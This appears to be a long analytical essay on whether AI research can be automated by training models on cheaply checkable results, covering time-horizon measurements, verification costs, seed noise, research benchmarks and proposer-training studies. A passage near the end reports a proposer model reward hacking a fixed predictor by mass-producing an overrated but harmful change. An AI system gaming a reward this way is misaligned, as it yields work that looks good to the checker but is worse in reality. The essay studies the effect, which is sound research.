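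The two benefits are hard to separate completely, because training on checks may have taught the models to write tests and persist with repairs. Checking is also not enough when a task needs ideas. Greenblatt gave the same system an AI research task that was also easy to check, which was to improve something people had already optimised well. It made between a few days' and slightly more than a week's progress, compared with months on the software projects, mainly because it was bad at finding good ideas and deciding which to pursue.

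### Tasks that call for judgment

In November 2026, METR added much longer tasks to its suite and some that no program can score. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that growth continued on the measured tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives a horizon of about a working week for recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months.

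Models did worse on tasks that require judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its own researchers judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The prediction would lead us to expect this, but it is about how fast models improve, and this result only shows how good they are. The models did improve at evaluation design. METR's staff had rated the models of a year earlier "clearly below the bar", and they rated Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". We can't tell whether that is slower than a tenfold increase in time horizon, because the two scales have no common unit. METR also has only a few such tasks, and most of the human times for its new suite are estimates. Matt Putz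 of METR told MIT Technology Review that work of this kind is "much harder to study, and especially to quantify".

### The mathematics of autumn 2026

Mathematics has the strictest checks of any field, and AI produced several major results there in the autumn of 2026, including the proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis. In October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), together with a version in the proof-checking language Lean. On November 30 Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a family of encryption methods meant to withstand quantum computers. An internal Claude model had found the results, a new attack and three arguments for the security of certain lattice systems. The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking'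 discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026) reports that Lean has checked these proofs too.

A Lean proof shows that a result is correct, but not how the model became able to find it. OpenAI's models found the local smoothing proof on October 18, and the Lean version followed a day later, so Lean seems to have confirmed a finished argument in this case. The models' training may or may not have included rewards from Lean.

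OpenAI's disclosures about an earlier batch of results have the same limitation. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes a release on October 6 that included summaries of an internal model's reasoning and formal versions of many proofs. These help mathematicians follow and check the arguments, but they do not show which problems the model practised on, how it was rewarded, or how much of its training data other models had written. Newsroom America repeats the widely accepted view that reinforcement learning has driven the gains in mathematics and coding, but the published proofs are not independent evidence for it.

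The day after that release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined an argument on which other work depended, and it revised fourteen more. Lean would reject a complete formal proof containing such an error, so the faulty argument presumably had no such proof. The same model evidently produced both sound and unsound mathematics, and it took a check to tell them apart. A developer who trained a new model on the whole batch on October 6 would have included the mistake in the training data.

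### Research tasks inside OpenAI

The tasks that OpenAI's researchers give their agents are a better guide to AI research than either mathematics or METR's suite. OpenAI published success rates for these tasks in November, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October, agents working without help completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the rise may not be due entirely to better models.

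Success also varied by type of work. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded without help 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems and 25% of the time at writing the inference and serving code that runs a finished model for users.

Checkability alone doesn't explain these two figures, because it would lead us to expect the reverse. A programmer can test serving code by comparing its outputs with those of a slower, correct version, and can measure its speed directly. Monitoring has no such test. An agent has to decide whether an odd movement in a graph is a fault or noise, and it may be hours before anyone knows which it was.

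The explanation can be reconciled with this result in two plausible ways, but both were suggested after the result was known, and someone could have devised equally plausible ones for the opposite result. First, serving code may take a lot of work to check in practice, even if it is easy to check in principle. It runs across many machines at once, and a test on one machine may miss faults that appear only under heavy load. Greenblatt lists distributed systems among the kinds of software that are hard to build by repeated small repairs. Second, monitoring may be easier than it sounds. If most training runs are healthy most of the time, an agent that reports no problem will usually be right. The two types of task may also differ in length, which clearly affects success. A fair test would have people rate tasks for checkability without knowing the success rates, and then compare tasks of the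 same length.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report with the same main title, explains that an AI agent classified the outcome of each task, and that the success rates covered only tasks for which the agent could establish what had happened. This leaves out the tasks that are hardest to check. OpenAI has since revised its method, but if the November figures have the same restriction, 46% is the success rate on the more checkable part of the work. According to the September report, people also stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

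Naam uses the November figures to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real work. Naam estimates that at 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's measurements are 33 times longer than the horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks and 41 times longer than the horizon on Google's. Greenblatt suggested a factor of only 2 or 3 for company tasks, but was comparing horizons at 50% success. The stricter standard makes a large difference if some tasks are impossible or badly specified. If a fifth of the tasks at every length are impossible, even a perfect agent could not succeed more than 80% of the time at any length.

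Real work also differs from benchmarks in ways other than checkability. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* noted that on the messier half of METR's earlier tasks, those most like real software work, no model tested by then had succeeded on more than 30% of them. METR could score these tasks, so they were hard for some reason other than the lack of a check.

### Rival explanations

Models may be good at programming and mathematics simply because they read an enormous amount of published work on both in pretraining. Greenblatt rules out memorised solutions as the whole explanation, since some of the large projects had no solution on the internet. Philosophers have also published a great deal, yet models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, although this is a single task. Wilf and colleagues' experiment with the Verus proof tool is stronger evidence that checking matters,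 because it held the human text constant. Removing the check cut the model's score on the starting problems by about half. That isolates the effect of a check on training, but only in a small model.

Another possible explanation is that AI companies have spent more on these fields. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR published descriptions of its tasks, and that most of those lasting between 1.5 and 3.5 hours are cybersecurity contests or machine-learning engineering. A company that wanted a longer horizon could generate training data for those skills or buy it from a vendor. Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, makes a similar objection and adds that companies can produce such data more easily for software than for fields where nobody can verify the results directly. His second point makes the two explanations less opposed. If companies spend more on programming partly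 because checks make the spending effective, then investment is one of the ways checkability leads to progress.

Investment could still have caused a temporary speedup. *METR time horizons now 10x year* calculated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute spending and could no longer grow faster than the total. Faisal gives a doubling time of 3.6 months for November 2026, which is also tenfold a year, so the slowdown had not begun by then.

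Search at run time, Greenblatt's second benefit, is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. AI companies now let agents work for very long periods. In October, OpenAI's median researcher had agent use worth $2,400 a day at list prices. An agent with that much computation can try many approaches to a checkable task and keep the one that works, but on a task without a check it cannot tell which attempt to keep. More computation would therefore widen the gap between the two kinds of task even if the models had learned nothing from checks in training. A company could measure how much of the gap comes from search by giving one model the same tasks twice, once with permission to run tests and once without.

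## How much of AI research can be checked cheaply?

AI research includes many kinds of work, and a test suite can settle whether some of it is correct but is useless for the rest. Estimating how much can be checked cheaply requires a list of the tasks involved, and standard job statistics are too coarse to provide one. O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of about 1,000 occupations, lists 15 tasks for computer and information research scientists. One is to analyse problems to "develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which covers almost anything an AI engineer does.

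### The tasks of AI research

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes a finer list of over sixty tasks at a frontier AI company. The tasks fall into six categories that follow the research cycle. Envisioning's *O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) gives these categories as Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate. Run, for instance, covers watching training runs for problems, keeping large clusters of chips working, and keeping the service that customers use reliable. Epoch's researchers split a task further if AI might automate its parts at very different times. They took particular care with tasks that need taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a training recipe, because people disagree about them.

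They also rated how far current AI automates each task on a scale from 0 to 5. AI adds nothing at 0, is occasionally convenient at 1, and assists while a person leads the work at 2. At 3 it does large chunks under close direction, at 4 it completes most of the task from a general request while a person supervises, and at 5 it needs little or no human involvement. Epoch AI calls the ratings quite subjective and warns that a list based on how people work could miss the way future AI systems make progress.

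The ratings are for automation, not checkability. An AI can draft a memo of key takeaways, one of Epoch's examples, but no program can check whether it picked the right ones. Still, the categories give a rough idea of which work can be checked. Programmers can test much of what they build, and software can detect a crashed run or an idle chip. In analysis, a computer can recompute a statistic but can't readily confirm that a researcher has explained it correctly. No program can check a team's decision about what to work on at the time the team makes it.

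### Which tasks come close

In an essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt sorted AI research tasks by whether they are easy and cheap to check and whether they need new ideas. Greenblatt concluded that not much of the research AI companies do today is cheap to check and also needs few new ideas.

The task best suited to easy checking is writing a fast version of an experiment or a model design from a precise specification. A programmer can run the fast version at small scale and compare its outputs with those of a slow version already known to be correct. Building well-specified internal tools is similar. Some experiments are also easy to check, mainly changes to prompts or to the software around a model, if there is a good benchmark that takes few resources to run.

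Most machine-learning experiments fail one of the two conditions, either because they are expensive to evaluate or because someone needs judgment to come up with the idea, set up the experiment or interpret the result. Even engineering can become expensive to check at full scale. For example, letting the parts of a large training run wait less for each other speeds it up but can affect what the model learns, and only an expensive run shows whether the extra speed was worth it.

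Greenblatt was unsure about building RL environments and about collecting and processing data. Both produce training data, so this uncertainty matters a great deal for the argument from cheap verification. A program can confirm that an environment runs, that a known solution passes, and that a model solves the task some of the time. But only a training run can show whether practising in that environment makes a model better at anything else. Greenblatt also did not know how much harm results if a fairly large share of environments are flawed. If the harm is small, the program's partial checks may be enough.

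Greenblatt therefore expected AIs that excel only at work that is easy to check to speed up AI research moderately, until the companies hit another bottleneck. But the effect could be larger. Much current progress comes from fairly uninteresting research, so very fast engineers with mediocre taste would help a lot. AIs vastly better than people at such work might even find large improvements through small experiments alone, if small experiments can reveal them.

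### A ladder of checks

The cost of a check depends heavily on the question being tested. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch to test which changes to the training recipe helped. They priced an hour on one Nvidia B200, a data-centre chip, at $14.208, Amazon's rental rate. Their 300 initial experiments averaged 14 GPU-hours each, or about $200. One of their larger set-ups, a 486-million-parameter model trained on 8 billion tokens, takes about 45 GPU-hours, or $640.

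The table uses these figures for small training runs. For the unit test, it uses the illustrative price of a tenth of a cent per check from the rejection-sampling example. The speed benchmark is assumed to take one minute on one B200.

| Check | Question it answers | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit test | Does this piece of code give the right output? | About a second | $0.001 |
| Speed benchmark | Is the code faster on the real chip? | About a minute | $0.24 |
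| Small training run | Does the change improve a small model? | 2 to 6 hours on eight GPUs | $200 to $640 |
| Full-scale run | Does the change improve the best model? | Up to months | Up to hundreds of millions of dollars |

The figure in the last row is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $500 million in 2024 on the final training runs of all the models it released, including GPT-4.5.

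Researchers can use checks that take little time and compute to weed out failures before running more demanding ones. If a new training objective crashes in a unit test, nobody needs to train a model with it. But an objective can pass every unit test and still make models worse, which more unit tests won't reveal.

Good engineering can make some checks much faster. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that had to find the best way to average 72 image-recognition models into one. The agent first arranged the models in GPU memory so that testing a combination took 0.38 seconds instead of about 190. It also tried a shortcut, averaging the models' outputs instead of the models themselves, but this did not rank the combinations reliably.

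### Seed noise

Even when a company can afford a training run, one run may not settle the question. Training starts from random numbers, and the model usually sees its data in a random order. A number called the seed fixes these random choices. Two runs with the same recipe but different seeds end with slightly different losses, a variation researchers call seed noise.

Lin and colleagues measured the noise between runs by training with each standard recipe three times. They scored most of the models in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of text, where lower is better. The 486-million-parameter model had a mean of 0.9959 and a standard deviation of 0.0008. A 153-million-parameter model trained on 4 billion tokens had a mean of 1.2939 and a standard deviation of 0.0056, seven times as large. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the noise, but they show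 that it can differ greatly between set-ups.

Suppose that a researcher runs the old recipe n times and the new one n times, and that each result has standard deviation σ. The difference between the two averages has standard deviation σ√(2/n). For a true gain of δ to be twice that size, the researcher needs

n = 8σ² / δ².

If the true gain is 0.002 bits per byte, checking one idea takes two runs of each recipe with the 486-million-parameter model. The noisier set-up needs 63 runs of each, or 126 in total. Halving the gain quadruples the number of runs needed.

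Noise is especially bad for rejection sampling. If a developer keeps every change whose single run beats the average of the standard recipe, about half of all changes that do nothing will pass. If the developer tries 100 of these useless changes and keeps the best, it will typically look about 2.5 standard deviations better than the standard recipe. Reinforcement learning is less affected, because errors tend to cancel out over thousands of attempts. But the model still needs more attempts to learn the same thing, and here each attempt requires a training run.

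### Gains that depend on scale

Repeating a small run many times gives a more precise estimate of how a change affects small models, but it leaves uncertain whether the same change helps large ones.

Researchers express an improvement as a compute-efficiency gain, meaning how many times more computation the old method would need to match the new one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a paper discussed in an Epoch AI essay on software progress, compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The Transformer's gain was 6.3 times at 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations of training and 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶. Naively extending the trend to 10²³ operations gives a total gain of over 20,000 times.

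On logarithmic scales, a straight line through the two measured gains falls to 0.9 at 10¹³ operations, and a value below 1 means no gain. If the trend holds at that scale, a researcher who tested only there would have rejected one of the most important designs in modern AI. A researcher could also wrongly accept a change that helps a small model but loses its advantage as training grows, which happens if loss falls more slowly with added computation under the new method than under the old one.

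According to the same paper, most of the efficiency gain between the LSTM and today's models came from the switch to the Transformer and from "Chinchilla rebalancing", which means training a smaller model on more text for the same amount of computation. The benefit of both changes grows with scale. The remaining innovations gave about the same gain at every scale but contributed very little. If that is right, small experiments are most reliable for testing these minor improvements.

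Epoch points out serious weaknesses in this evidence. The experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ operations, so the figure for 10²³ is an extrapolation across five orders of magnitude. The paper also did not measure gains from better data, which Epoch thinks may explain most of the progress.

Scale-dependence is also less of an obstacle if researchers test at several sizes. The Transformer's growing advantage was already visible between 10¹⁵ and 3 × 10¹⁶ operations, both tiny by present standards. A verifier could therefore reward the trend across sizes rather than the result at one size. This requires several runs per idea, and seed noise makes a trend harder to measure than a single difference.

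Results can fail to carry over even between models of similar size. Lin and colleagues tested a change to how the learning rate (the size of each training adjustment) falls towards the end of training. The change improved all 15 runs in one family of models but only one of eight in another, whose standard recipe already reduced the rate to about zero.

### What 25,600 experiments would cost

Lin and colleagues wanted to train a model to propose better training recipes, and worked out the price of doing so with RLVR and real experiments. They assumed a training run with 100 updates. Each update would use 32 research situations, consisting of a task and some earlier results, and the model would make 8 proposals for each situation. That makes

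100 × 32 × 8 = 25,600 proposals.

If each proposal needs a 45-GPU-hour training run, the total is 1,152,000 GPU-hours, or $16.4 million. Running each one three times to reduce seed noise would triple that cost. If each proposal instead cost $200, the average for their own experiments, the total would be about $5 million.

Time is also a constraint, because each update has to wait for the results of the one before. An experiment takes 5.6 hours on eight GPUs, so 100 updates take over three weeks, even if all 256 experiments in an update run at once on 2,048 GPUs.

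One $640 check costs as much as 640,000 unit tests at the price in the table. It also costs far more than generating the idea it tests, whereas checking usually costs less than doing. The proposals in this study had at most 20,000 tokens, which would cost 20 cents at the output price of OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol. The check therefore costs over 3,000 times as much as the proposal, leaving aside the programming needed to implement it. In this respect, a new training recipe is more like Wei's example of a diet than like a sudoku.

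Few ideas work, either. Most of the set-ups that Lin and colleagues tested used ordinary language models, which produce text in order. In those set-ups, 22.5% of the untrained model's proposals beat the standard recipe by more than twice the seed noise. At $640 per run, each proposal worth keeping would cost about $2,800, compared with 5.5 cents in the earlier rejection-sampling example.

Lin and colleagues concluded that they needed a substitute for most of the experiments, and used another model's predictions of the results. A cost of $16.4 million is prohibitive for a university laboratory, but not for a frontier AI company. Epoch AI estimated that research and development computing cost OpenAI about $5 billion in 2024 and Anthropic $4.1 billion in 2025, so the whole programme would have taken 0.3% or 0.4% of a year's budget. Spending has grown quickly since. Epoch AI's *The finances of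 AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, which includes the cost of serving customers, Anthropic spends $16.4 million in less than four hours.

A company could not afford the same programme with large models. A $640 run involves about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations. With runs a hundred times larger, the 25,600 experiments would cost $1.6 billion. With runs a thousand times larger, each still well below 10²³ operations, they would cost $16 billion. That is about a third of the $50 billion OpenAI has committed to spending on computing for all purposes in 2026, according to Epoch AI.

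The third premise of the argument, that checks are cheap enough to run at the scale of training, therefore holds for experiments on small models but not on large ones. A company could train an AI researcher on tens of thousands of small experiments and hope that its skill carries over to large ones. Greenblatt thinks this might not be very hard, and adds that some of the training could use experiments that cost many times more than the AI's own work on them. Only a few of these experiments could be at the scale of the company's best models.

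### Benchmarks for AI research

A benchmark turns a piece of research into a task with a score. Its designers choose a problem and a starting point, limit the time and computing power, and decide in advance how to measure the result. METR's RE-Bench (2024) is an early example that tested AI agents against human experts. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes it as seven machine-learning research-engineering problems. The same survey covers benchmarks in which agents reproduce experiments from 51 published papers or carry out 12 expert-written extensions of papers.

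AIRS-Bench gives agents more freedom. It has 20 tasks from machine-learning papers, provides no starting code, and allows 24 hours on one GPU (*AI Research Preference Models*, 2026). Its score compares an agent's result with the worst result of any agent and the best published one. The scale is logarithmic, so cutting the remaining error from 10% to 1% counts as much as cutting it from 1% to 0.1%.

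AI4AI-Bench, from August 2026, tests how well agents design better training algorithms, the ability most relevant to self-improvement. Chi and colleagues took ten research codebases, each with a different kind of algorithm. An agent has four hours on one GPU to change the code, and can test its ideas without limit on a quick stand-in for the final measurement. The researchers then run the code from scratch for up to twelve hours, and an evaluator the agent cannot access scores the result. At the B200 price, an average attempt costs about $75 to produce, including $18 for the AI model, and up to $170 to check.

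A score of 0 means the resulting model is useless, 0.1 means the result matches the original algorithm's, and 1 is the best value the measurement allows. Chi and colleagues chose a graded score partly so that developers could train agents on these tasks even when every attempt falls short of the original.

They tested six systems at various levels of reasoning effort, for 290 attempts in all. The average score was 0.166, and 124 attempts (43%) scored below 0.1, which means they did worse than the code they started from. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average, 0.250, though newer models such as GPT-6 Astra may score higher. The scoring is also strict. On one task, a score of 1 would require a language model to predict every word of a text with certainty, which is impossible.

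A second language model was able to classify 263 of the submitted changes. Of these, 141 affected only how training was run, such as how long it lasted or how large each adjustment was. The other 122 altered how the model learned, through its objective, feedback, update rule or data. These 122 scored 0.226 on average, compared with 0.126 for the other 141. Stronger systems altered how the model learned more often, so these changes may not have caused the higher scores. At the lowest reasoning effort, 8% of submissions made this kind of change, compared with 64% at the highest.

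The results also varied widely, which the averages don't show. On one task, training a model to solve Sokoban puzzles, several agents reached a perfect or nearly perfect score. Those with perfect scores replaced reinforcement learning with imitation of optimal moves, which works well only when a program can compute those moves. On another task, fine-tuning a small model to write code, only one of the 29 configurations clearly improved on the original model, raising the share of correct programs from 12.7% to 13.8%.

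These benchmarks show that parts of AI research can be scored automatically, but the designers have already done some of the research by choosing a problem and a measure of success. An agent in AI4AI-Bench never has to decide whether a better Sokoban player is worth building, or which projects deserve more computing. The tasks also take little computing to check, because Chi and colleagues admitted a codebase only if they could reproduce its measurement within half a day on a single GPU. That rule excludes any research that needs a larger run.

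## Can models learn from the results of AI experiments?

A developer can use an agent's score on a research task as a reward, so each experiment produces training data as well as a finding. Researchers have tried running every experiment a model proposes, and have also tried having a second model predict most of the results.

### Training on real results

*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that automatically implements and tests a model's research ideas. One model, the ideator, describes an idea in plain English. A coding model then drafts ten versions of the code changes, with up to two revisions of any that do not fit the existing code. The first version that fits goes to a GPU cluster, which runs the experiment and returns a score.

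The ideator worked on two problems. The pretraining problem was to improve the recipe for training a 124-million-parameter language model for a fixed 25 minutes, and the score was 1 divided by the final loss. The post-training problem was to improve the reinforcement learning algorithm used to teach a 1.5-billion-parameter model mathematics, and the score was the model's accuracy.

Si and colleagues first used the scores to guide a search, without training the ideator. In each of ten rounds, the ideator wrote 50 or 80 ideas. Given earlier ideas and their scores, it combined some that had beaten the starting code and tried to come up with entirely different ones. The researchers compared the best results with those of the top student in a Stanford course that had assigned the mathematics problem, and with those of the leader of a public contest in fast pretraining.

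| | Mathematics accuracy | Time to reach a target loss |
|---|---|---|
| Starting code | 48.0% | 35.9 minutes |
| Best idea from the search | 69.4% | 19.7 minutes |
| Best human result | 68.8% | 2.1 minutes |

The three models that Si and colleagues tried clearly used the results of their experiments. On the pretraining problem, GPT-5 found better ideas through the search than by writing the same number of ideas without feedback. However, only Claude Opus 4.5 kept improving as the search went on, while the other two levelled off early. The models were from late 2025, and newer ones would presumably do better.

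The search improved the recipes but not the ideator, so Si and colleagues trained an ideator, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B, with GRPO, using the experimental scores as rewards. An idea whose code failed received a reward of 0. For the pretraining problem, each round tested 128 ideas at once on eight GPUs apiece, or 1,024 GPUs in total.

The average reward rose on both problems, from 0.253 to 0.343 in mathematics and from 0.194 to 0.246 in pretraining. The best reward in each round went up and down with no clear trend.

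Much of the rise in average reward, from 0.194 to 0.246, may have come from more ideas running successfully rather than from better ideas. The unchanged pretraining code reached a loss of 3.255, which earns a reward of 0.307, so even after training the average idea earned less than the code it was supposed to improve. If every idea that ran had only matched that code, an increase in the share that ran from 63% to 80% would explain the whole rise.

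The ideas also became less varied. At the start, 51 of the 128 pretraining ideas proposed one of two simple changes, either swapping one standard normalisation layer for another or averaging the model's weights over recent checkpoints. By the end, 119 of 128 did. The ideator's reasoning became much shorter, probably because ideas that followed long reasoning were more complicated and failed more often. Si and colleagues tried showing the ideator earlier ideas, rewarding longer reasoning and penalising repetition, but saw no clear gain in the early rounds and stopped.

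### Rewarding the best idea instead of the average

GRPO raises the average reward, which favors repeating a safe idea once the ideator finds one. The scoring rule on the pretraining problem made this worse. The best idea from the search reached a loss of 3.141, which earns a reward of 0.318, only 0.011 more than the starting code. A crash earns zero, 0.307 less than the starting code. An idea as good as the best one in the search would therefore earn less on average than changing nothing if its code failed more than about 3.5% of the time.

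In the same month, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, argued that standard reinforcement learning has the wrong goal for discovery, where one excellent solution matters more than many decent ones. They trained a model to maximise

J = log E[e^(βR)],

where R is the reward, E is the average over attempts, and a larger β puts more weight on the highest rewards. Suppose that a safe idea always earns 0.5, while a risky one earns 1 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise. The safe idea has the higher average, 0.5 against 0.1. With β = 10, however, J is 5.0 for the safe idea and 7.7 for the risky one. Their method also starts many attempts from the best earlier solutions, so improvements can build on each other.

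Using this method, an open-weight OpenAI model wrote a program for a GPU competition that ran in 2,198 microseconds on an Nvidia A100, compared with 4,531 for the best human entry. On the newer H100, the margin was smaller, 1,161 against 1,371. Reinforcement learning can therefore improve the best result as well as the average. But Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained the model on a single problem and wanted only the solution, not a model that would do better on others. They could also make 25,600 attempts, for about $500 in training costs, because timing a program that runs in microseconds takes very little computing.

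### Predicting results from past experiments

A research world model predicts the result of an AI experiment without running it. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, tested whether ordinary language models can do this. They gathered 2,653 records of real experiments in nine settings, covering pretraining, post-training and how to run finished models efficiently. Each record describes a starting recipe, a change to it and the measured gain. The experiments took 171,862 GPU-hours, an average of about 65 each.

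Wang and colleagues put some of the records in Claude Opus 5's prompt and had it predict the gains from other changes. They then measured the correlation between its ranking of the changes and the actual ranking, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The correlation averaged 0.506 across five settings without records and 0.774 with records from the same setting.

Records from other settings also helped, but less. In five settings that involved pretraining small language models, the correlation rose from 0.628 to 0.729 when Claude saw 244 records from the other four settings and none from the one in question.

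A simple statistical method that looks up similar past changes did poorly at this kind of transfer, with an average correlation of 0.36. For example, many recipes had improved after switching to Muon, an algorithm for adjusting a model's weights, so the method predicted that a Muon variant would improve a recipe that already used Muon by 0.018 bits per byte. The variant made the loss worse by 0.036. Claude predicted that the loss would worsen by 0.035 without seeing any records, evidently because it took the existing recipe into account.

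Better rankings also led to better choices of experiment. When Claude picked 3 of 16 candidates, the gain it lost by missing the best one fell by 58.2% on average with records from the same setting, and by 52.2% with records from other settings. Over eight rounds of three experiments each, the best gain found was 15.8% higher with records from the same setting and 11.6% higher with records from other settings. Claude always chose among ready-made candidates, whereas *AI Research Preference Models* tested an agent that generated its own. Predicting which candidates to run raised the agent's average score on AIRS-Bench from 0.684 to 0.711, or to 0.729 if it could also run small pilot experiments.

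In one pretraining setting, Wang and colleagues tested 13 language models, and the worst model with records ranked changes better (0.64) than the best model without them (0.62). Claude scored 0.65 when it reasoned for as long as possible without records, and 0.89 when it reasoned minimally with them. An AI company's own archive of experiments, including the failures, may therefore be valuable data that its models cannot replace by reasoning longer.

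The methods above all put records in a prompt. *MLE-World* (Ko, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead fine-tuned a small model on 497,056 logged programs from 17 machine-learning competition tasks. The model's predictions of what a program would print matched the real output 77.9% of the time, compared with 41.1% for the better of two much larger models without this training. The test programs were new but came from the same 17 tasks. A research agent that used the predictions, and ran the program when the predictor's confidence was low, did better with less computing. Collecting that many records is practical only when the runs are short. At $200 per run, the average for the small pretraining experiments that Lin and colleagues priced, it would cost about $99 million.

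### Training on predicted results

Lin and colleagues used a research world model to train a better proposer of experiments. Their method, LM2LM, involves three models. The proposer is Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol predicts results, and its GPT-6 Astra writes the code for the experiments that the researchers actually run. Training goes as follows:

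1. The researchers run 100 experiments and put the results in GPT-6 Sol's prompt.
2. The proposer sees a task, such as improving the recipe for a particular small language model, along with up to eight earlier results. It writes eight proposals.
3. GPT-6 Sol predicts the gain from each proposal.
4. A program turns the predictions into rewards. It divides each one by a typical gain for the task and caps it, so that no single task or extreme prediction dominates. It adds a bonus for kinds of change that are rare among the eight, and ranks repeats below every new, workable proposal.
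5. Reinforcement learning makes proposals with above-average rewards more likely.
6. At three points in training, the researchers run 31 to 38 of the proposals that GPT-6 Sol rates highest. They add the real results to its prompt, which corrects later predictions.

Over 96 training steps, the proposer wrote about 24,600 proposals, and the researchers ran 100 of them. Including the 100 experiments at the start, they did 200 real runs. The runs and predictions cost about $40,000, and the reinforcement learning cost another $16,000. Lin and colleagues had estimated that running every proposal would cost $16.4 million.

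The proposer trained on 40 tasks, and Lin and colleagues tested it on 10 others with different model sizes or amounts of training. They ran every test proposal as an actual experiment, with four proposals in each of 60 research situations involving ordinary language models. The table gives gains in thousandths of a bit per byte.

| Proposer | Average gain | Best of four | Harmful proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
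| Qwen3.8-27B before training | −7.94 | 11.39 | 70.4% |
| Same, with 300 records in its prompt | 4.04 | 16.54 | 40.8% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 6.51 | 8.79 | 52.5% |
| GPT-6 Sol, with 300 records in its prompt | 6.15 | 11.27 | 29.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B fine-tuned on all records | −12.19 | 5.51 | 71.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B fine-tuned on successes only | −22.95 | 9.69 | 66.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B trained with LM2LM | 17.06 | 23.40 | 39.2% |

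LM2LM reduced loss by an average of 1.28%. The best of four proposals improved along with the average, unlike the best ideas in Si and colleagues' experiment. The bonus for variety and the penalty for repetition may have helped, but the best of four is much easier to raise than the best of 128. LM2LM also had the highest average gain in 18 situations with diffusion models, which fill in masked words instead of writing text in order.

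Fine-tuning the proposer only on records of experiments that showed a gain, a form of rejection sampling, made it much worse. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the small number of examples. Only 76 successful records involved ordinary language models, and each came from a single run, so some of the gains may have been random variation between seeds. The same records were useful in a prompt, where a model could reason about why a change had worked.

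The difference in average gain between LM2LM (17.06) and GPT-6 Sol (6.15) overstates how consistently LM2LM did better. It beat GPT-6 Sol with records in only 51.7% of situations. Most of its advantage came from 12 situations involving Qwen3-design models, where its average gain was 67.58. Without those, it averaged 4.42, compared with 3.09 for the best alternative. On NanoChat, a small open-source design whose recipe left little room for improvement, LM2LM's proposals were slightly harmful on average, and GPT-6 Sol with records did better in all 17 situations.

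Lin and colleagues also trained a proposer without any Qwen3 tasks or records and then tested it on Qwen3. It averaged a gain of 53.72. GPT-6 Sol averaged 21.63 with records from the other designs in its prompt and 20.19 without them, so the records helped it very little. The trained proposer had therefore learned something that carried over to an unfamiliar design. But the test covered only one design and 12 situations, and two of the training designs used the same text and evaluation as Qwen3.

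### When nobody corrects the predictor

Lin and colleagues repeated the training with a predictor that kept its first 100 records and never received new results. They measured how often it ranked the better of two proposals for the same situation higher, where random guessing would be right half the time. The fixed predictor's accuracy fell from 0.72 after 16 training steps to 0.37 after 128, so by the end the proposer would have learned more if the rankings had been reversed. The corrected predictor's accuracy stayed at 0.61 or above.

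The proposals had changed while the predictor stayed fixed. Reinforcement learning makes highly rated proposals more common, including any that the predictor overrates, which is a form of reward hacking. One such proposal changed how much text a NanoChat model processes between adjustments to its weights. The first 100 records contained no example of this change, and GPT-6 Sol gave it a reward of about +1 when its real effect was worth about −1.5. With the fixed predictor, the share of NanoChat proposals making this change grew from about 30% to 79%. In the corrected version, the researchers ran seven of these proposals at the first opportunity, and five made the model worse. GPT-6 Sol then rated the change −1.66, and the share of proposals making it fell to 8%.

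To confirm that the new records made the difference, Lin and colleagues had GPT-6 Sol score the same late proposals twice. It ranked 46% of pairs correctly with the original records and 61% with the updated ones.

An accuracy of 61% sounds poor for a verifier, but it can be enough for training. Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models*, split a predictor's error into two parts:

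predicted reward = real reward + bias + noise.

Noise, such as seed noise, largely cancels out in reinforcement learning, but bias does not, because the predictor makes the same mistake each time. Yang and colleagues proved, under standard assumptions, that a fixed bias limits how good the agent can become, no matter how long it trains.

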